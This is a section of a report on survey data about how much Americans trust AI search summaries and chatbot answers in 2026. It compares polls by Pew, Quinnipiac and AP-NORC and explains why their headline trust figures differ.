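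### How far the public trusts AI answers in 2026

The newest national figures come from an August 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,166 American adults. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 59% of adults see these summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% a year earlier. Among people who have seen them, 58% have at least some trust in the information, up from 53% (Inland News Today, 2026, reprinting Pew's findings).

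Polls by Quinnipiac University (2026) and by AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked about AI information more generally and seem to have found less trust:

| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2026 | US adults who had seen AI search summaries | 7% trust them a lot, another 51% have some trust, and 41% have little or none |
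| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | US adults, including 27% who had never used AI tools | 21% think they can trust AI information most or almost all of the time, 49% only some of the time and 27% hardly ever |
| AP-NORC, 2026 | US adults | 49% are not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search is reliable and factual |

Much of the gap between Pew's 58% and Quinnipiac's 21% comes from how the middle answers are counted. Pew's figure includes people with only "some" trust, while Quinnipiac's leaves out people who trust AI "only some of the time". Adding them raises Quinnipiac's figure to 70%. In both surveys, very few people express strong trust.

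People are using AI more despite low trust in it. AP-NORC found that daily use of chatbots rose from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and daily use of AI search results rose from 7% to 15%. Confidence in the information also improved somewhat over that period.

In the same Pew survey, 57% of people who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Only 29% found it easy to tell what was true, while 36% found it difficult and 34% weren't sure, according to the newsletter Plainspoke (2026). These users seem less confident in their judgment than those in the survey by Warren and colleagues, but the questions differed, and telling true news from false may be harder than judging an ordinary answer.

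None of these polls can show whether the public trusts AI too much. The rise from 53% to 58% could reflect better summaries, greater familiarity or growing over-trust. Some people who say they trust AI answers may not mean that they believe the answers are correct. When the Reuters Institute asked people why they trusted AI search answers, speed and convenience were a dominant theme. One person's explanation began, "Because it's fast and saves me time".
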